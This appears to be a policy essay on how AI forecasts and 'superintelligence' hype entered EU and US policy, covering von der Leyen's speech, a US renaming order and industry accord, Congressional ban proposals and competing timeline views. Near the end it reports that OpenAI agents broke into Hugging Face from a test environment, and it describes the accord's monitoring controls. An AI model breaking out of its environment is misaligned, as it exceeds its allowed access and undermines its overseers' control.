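On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave a speech on the European Union's next long-term budget. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she added (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*). She had been more guarded eighteen months earlier, when she said she did not know how close such machines were, and that some people expected them within five years and others did not (von der Leyen, 2023, *Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit*).

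The forecast was a small part of the budget speech. Von der Leyen wanted more freedom to move money around, because the EU had committed 90% of its budget in advance and set aside less than 4% for flexible use. She cited AI, along with floods and storms, as an example of how unpredictable the world is. Her argument required only that nobody can foresee technology seven years ahead, so giving a date for human-like reasoning did not strengthen it.

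The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) asked the Commission for the documents behind the claim. About three months later, the Commission answered that it had relied on its staff's professional knowledge and on scientific literature, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). The Commission named four experts: Amodei, Altman, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, and Yoshua Bengio. Combs reports that it also supplied quotations, in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (2025).

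On 10 November the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. It had 73 signatories that day (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025), and over 200 people had signed within a week. The signatories called the executives' predictions "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (quoted in peberanek, *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025). They also asked the Commission to assess such claims carefully and to obtain independent scientific advice (CADE, *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*).

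The letter names Amodei, Huang and Altman as the Commission's sources but leaves out Bengio, a university professor who does not sell AI models. The complaint about financial interests is therefore fair for three of the four experts. Bengio had also chaired the first International AI Safety Report, of January 2025, which recorded that experts disagreed about whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. Von der Leyen gave a single year, although the Commission could have taken this range from one of the experts it named.

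Few cases of influence are as well documented as this one, but some doubt remains because the Commission produced its list after the speech. L'Indipendente reports that the ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission's answer contained a link associated with ChatGPT. If staff used a chatbot to look for supporting quotations after the request arrived, the list shows how they defended the sentence but may not show where the speechwriter found it.

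A spokesperson then told reporters that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year. "We are saying that progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested," the spokesperson said, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. This claim about a trend is much easier to support than von der Leyen's forecast that AI would approach a particular ability in 2026.

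Her sentence was hype because she gave no evidence for it and did not explain how close counts as "approach". The mathematical proofs of 2026 don't change that. But the scientists also went too far when they called the statement inaccurate in November 2025, before the year in question had begun. An AI system had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad four months earlier. This was evidence about only one kind of reasoning, but it made a flat denial premature.

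Shrishak and Birhane (2025) argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that such talk has already cost Europeans money. They quote the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". This is good evidence that the companies' vocabulary has entered official policy. That vocabulary cannot have come from von der Leyen's speech, because the Commission published the plan in April 2025, a month before she spoke.

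Shrishak and Birhane's evidence about spending is less convincing. They mention the Commission's own generative AI project, which should cost about €7 million over three years, but a tool for office staff can be worth buying even if AGI never arrives. The EU's aim to triple data centre capacity within five to seven years is a better example because it depends on a forecast of demand. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, so a wrong forecast would be expensive. Still, ordinary growth in cloud computing could justify some of that building, and Shrishak and Birhane do not show how much the Commission would drop if it stopped expecting AGI.

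Precise figures are easier to trace than phrases. In 2025 the EU's research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, appeared to draw on a study that claimed researchers using AI discovered 44% more materials. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology had disowned the study in May, and a Commission spokesperson did not deny that it was her source, Science|Business reported. Anyone can look up the 44% figure and find out what happened to the paper, but a weak claim about "human reasoning" can circulate for longer because nobody can trace it that way.

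The European Commission has also published more careful language. Its summary of the first meeting of the Expert Forum on Frontier AI reports that experts consider AI poised to drive "one of the most consequential technology shifts in recent history". The Commission does not date the shift or compare AI with human minds, and it links to a full list of the forum's members, so readers can check which members have a commercial interest in AI.

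### "Super Intelligence" in American policy

On 22 September 2026 US President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes AI "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he signed an order, published on the White House website as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, reports, websites and other documents that are not statutes. Agencies do not have to change existing regulations or contracts.

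The order's preamble describes today's most advanced systems as the start of "a new era of Super Intelligence", but its definition is much broader. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the relevant section, which gives the new term the same meaning that federal law already gives artificial intelligence: machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. A spam filter and a program that recommends films both meet that definition, though neither is close to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

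An official who writes that an agency "uses Super Intelligence" may therefore mean software that sorts mail. The order imposes no new duty on companies and gives agencies no new power over them. It asks Trump's science adviser to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence, which only Congress could enact, within 60 days, by 28 November. The adviser must also consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. If the new definition were narrower, some ordinary software would have no official name under the order, because agencies may no longer call it AI.

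Trump seems to have wanted a better brand name more than a description of a new ability. Hindustan Times describes the aim as improving the technology's image, at a time when 71% of people in a Quinnipiac poll wanted stricter guardrails, and Trump's own remarks about the word "artificial" fit that explanation. There is little evidence that he adopted the term because executives had announced superintelligence. He told reporters that the "biggest, smartest and greatest people anywhere in the world" had changed the name, but Business Today's account does not identify any of them. He may have picked up "superintelligence" from Altman and others, who had made the word familiar.

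On the day of the order, Trump and six technology leaders signed a one-page agreement. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* gives its full title as the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence: A Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities*. The signatories were Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. They committed their companies to four layers of control:

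1. Internal controls that monitor models in training and in use, especially for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and stop them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

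The commitments in the White House AI accord barely depend on superintelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which places duties on companies "training and deploying frontier models", meaning the most advanced ones. The quoted passages don't define "Super Intelligence" or "frontier". This vagueness does little harm here, because all six companies signed by name and the controls would be useful for today's models.

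The greater weakness is enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it created no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names neither a common auditor nor a single method of testing, so each company can choose its own. The signatories did write that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Even without a new statute, a public promise can have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers about their practices. Nobody has tested whether that would work for the accord.

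On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. It is to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (by about 1 February 2027), according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The law firm contrasts this light approach with a June order under which the government was to examine frontier models before release, though that review was also voluntary. The government thus adopted more dramatic language just as it settled for letting companies police themselves.

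Governments have also used the term in diplomacy. After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries, Axios reported. Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement the next day, according to The Express Tribune. The two governments could agree to talk without agreeing on the name because neither name commits them to anything. In a treaty limiting superintelligence, the difference would matter a great deal, because each side could claim that the limit covered something else.

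| Text | What "Super Intelligence" refers to | Definition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 29 September | All AI, including simple software | The existing legal definition of AI | Agencies change their wording |
| White House Accord, 29 September | In practice, the most advanced models | None in the published excerpts | Voluntary promises by six companies |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | AI policy in general | None announced | Coordination and a report |
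| US–China dialogue, September | The subject of the talks, which Beijing calls AI | None announced | Further meetings |

The new usage makes real claims about superintelligence harder to follow. When Alexandr Wang wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving", Common Dreams had to explain to its readers that he was not using the word as the president does, to mean AI.

### Warnings in Congress

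Members of Congress used Wang's post more directly. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, asked how many more engineers and scientists at leading AI companies had to warn about catastrophe before Congress regulated those companies. She called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, citing Geoffrey Hinton, demanded both measures and a national moratorium on data centres.

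Hinton had warned in September 2026 that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. He was estimating the time left to make laws, not predicting that superintelligence would arrive within a year, and his "maybe" allows for a good deal of error. Ansari said that action "can't wait until 2027", a stricter deadline, since Hinton's year would last until that autumn.

In both cases the politicians cited the warnings openly, but that does not mean the warnings changed their minds. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, two months before Wang's post. It would prohibit the development and deployment of superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency. Sanders had already called for a moratorium on data centres in December 2025, so Wang's post gave him a new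 occasion to argue for a position he already held. Hinton's remark came in the same month as the bill, but that is weak evidence that one led to the other, because bills usually take weeks or longer to draft.

Citing Wang also has a drawback for people who want to restrain his company. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with much of the post but noticed that Wang did not offer to slow Meta down or ask the government to do so. He wanted public debate to "stop taking its cues from the AI industry". The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein went further and denied that superintelligence was coming. A politician whose main evidence is an executive's alarm has a weak case if the executive later says the danger has passed. Hinton is a better witness in this respect because he no longer works for an AI company, though his deadline is still a judgement rather than a measurement.

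Politicians can also use the same warnings to attack the people who make them. Nextgov, a news site for federal technology officials, quotes Senator Jon Ossoff's speech on election night in November, in which he described "titans of Silicon Valley" who dig bunkers for themselves while warning that their own product risks human extinction. He could make this criticism without believing in the danger himself. Two weeks later the site published Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, under a headline that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

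A legal ban would require a much better definition than any of these speeches provides. Federal prosecutors would have to show that a particular system was superintelligent, ideally before it was finished, and Bostrom's definition includes nothing they could measure. Legislators could use a stand-in, such as the computing power used in training or the score on specified tests, but companies would then have a reason to stay just below the threshold. Trump's executive order would not settle the question, because its definition applies only where no statute provides another. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

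### What moved local officials

The best data on how officials' views have changed come from local government. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials in American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and again in May and June 2023, after the release.

| View | 2022 | 2023 |
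|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats who agree | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans who agree | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

About 500 officials answered each time. With samples that size, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than six percentage points, so the 18-point rise in support for regulation is almost certainly real. The change among Republicans is especially striking because support grew from a minority to a clear majority.

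The cause is less certain. Hatz and colleagues point to ChatGPT but acknowledge that they cannot rule out other influences. Officials could try ChatGPT, but they also heard new warnings about AI. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. In late May, at about the time of the second survey, the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. To separate the effect of the product from that of the warnings, researchers would have had to ask officials what they had used and what they had read.

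In Hatz and colleagues' survey, only 30% of the officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 52% did not. Officials who feel uninformed have to rely on other people's descriptions, so they may be more open to strong language than specialists are. But the officials did not accept every proposal that came with the alarm about AI. While 80% wanted stricter data privacy rules and 76% wanted retraining for workers, 58% rejected a universal basic income. Their existing politics seem to have limited how much AI changed their views on policy. The survey ended three years before executives announced the singularity, so it doesn't cover how officials reacted to that.

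Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world also rose, from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023, according to *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report for policymakers by the European think tank CFG. The report describes this as nearly doubling, but the increase is 74%. A count of mentions also doesn't distinguish warnings about AI from praise.

### Two descriptions and the policies that follow

Policy depends on whether officials think they have a few years or a few decades. The July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* expresses the view that a rapid transition is already under way. CFG had earlier reached a similar conclusion, arguing that shorter expert timelines make present policy decisions "disproportionately important".

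The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the opposing view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI and that its largest effects will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products that use it, and adoption, when people change how they work. Electric motors, for example, brought only small gains until owners rebuilt their factories around electricity, which took about forty years. A better model speeds up the first stage but does little to speed up adoption in a hospital, which has to retrain its staff and satisfy its regulator.

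| | Rapid transition | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the pace | AI that speeds up AI research | How quickly people and institutions adapt |
| Time for governments to act | Months or a few years | Decades for the largest effects |
| Policies it supports | Power to pause development, outside evaluators in the laboratories, agreements with rival countries | Stronger defences, incident reporting, help for institutions that adopt AI |
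| Policies it opposes | Waiting for clear harm | Restricting powerful models to a few licensed companies |
| Evidence against it | Research at the leading companies stops accelerating | Science or the economy speeds up sharply within a few years |

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such restrictions because they think that governments could hardly enforce them and that depending on a few companies would make the world more fragile when one failed. They favour resilience, the ability to absorb a failure and recover.

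So far the evidence supports parts of both views. METR found faster progress at Anthropic, which fits a rapid transition, at least inside one company. But no one has measured an acceleration in science as a whole, and that is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption. Their argument is weakest for dangers that do not depend on adoption. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, before any customer had decided to use them for such work. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was an ordinary security failure that ordinary measures can fix, and the accord's first layer of controls is based on much the same assumption.

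The two men narrowed the disagreement in later replies. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with several people who wrote *AI 2027*. The two groups agreed that a much stronger AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that today's methods for making AI do what people intend are inadequate. They also agreed that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion and that transparency and audits are worthwhile. A government can therefore adopt several useful measures without deciding which group is right about when such AI will arrive.

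### A range without odds

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio also chaired, takes neither side. It says that progress until 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, for instance because data or energy runs short. It says progress could equally continue at its present pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

This wording has advantages. More than a hundred experts worked on the report, and they would probably never have agreed on a single forecast. The wording also keeps the possibility of rapid change in front of officials who might otherwise dismiss it, and it avoids von der Leyen's mistake of choosing one year. The Commission's spokesperson later defended her in similar terms, saying that responsible planning means "preparing for different scenarios".

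The forecast's three paths range from plateau to rapid acceleration, so whatever happens by 2030 will probably fit one of them, and nobody will be able to check whether the forecast was right. Ministers can quote it to support either doing nothing or taking emergency powers. Like OpenAI's "cannot rule out", the word "plausible" gives no probabilities, and the right policy may depend on them.

The word "plausible" may be enough to justify a light measure but far too little to justify a burdensome one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that rapid acceleration would cause 100 units of harm if governments did nothing. A duty to report incidents imposes a burden of 1 unit and prevents a tenth of the harm, so it is worth having if the chance of acceleration is above 10%. A long pause imposes a burden of 30 units and prevents half of the harm, so it is worth having only if the chance is above 60%.

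Acting on a false alarm can do lasting damage. In 1976 the American government feared a deadly influenza pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, but several hundred of those vaccinated developed a rare form of paralysis, and the programme became a standard example for people who distrusted later campaigns. An unnecessary pause in AI development could delay medical research, and it might make voters ignore a better-founded warning later. A government that wrongly expects AGI next year may also respond by spending billions on data centres instead of restricting development.

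Missing a real warning is worse when the danger grows quickly. Cases of Covid-19 in Britain were doubling every few days in March 2020. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, who had advised the government, later told Parliament that a lockdown one week earlier would have at least halved the deaths in the first wave. By the time the figures were beyond dispute, the government had lost much of its chance to act with less disruption. If AI begins to accelerate its own development, governments that wait for proof could face the same problem, made harder because private companies would hold the early figures.

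Legislators can reduce both risks by writing the condition into the law. Light duties, such as reporting incidents and admitting outside evaluators, could apply immediately. Stricter limits would take effect only if those evaluators found, for example, that a company's models were improving at four times their earlier rate after accounting for computing power and staff. The law would not need to mention superintelligence, but it would have to give evaluators access to the kind of internal data that Anthropic removed from METR's published report.
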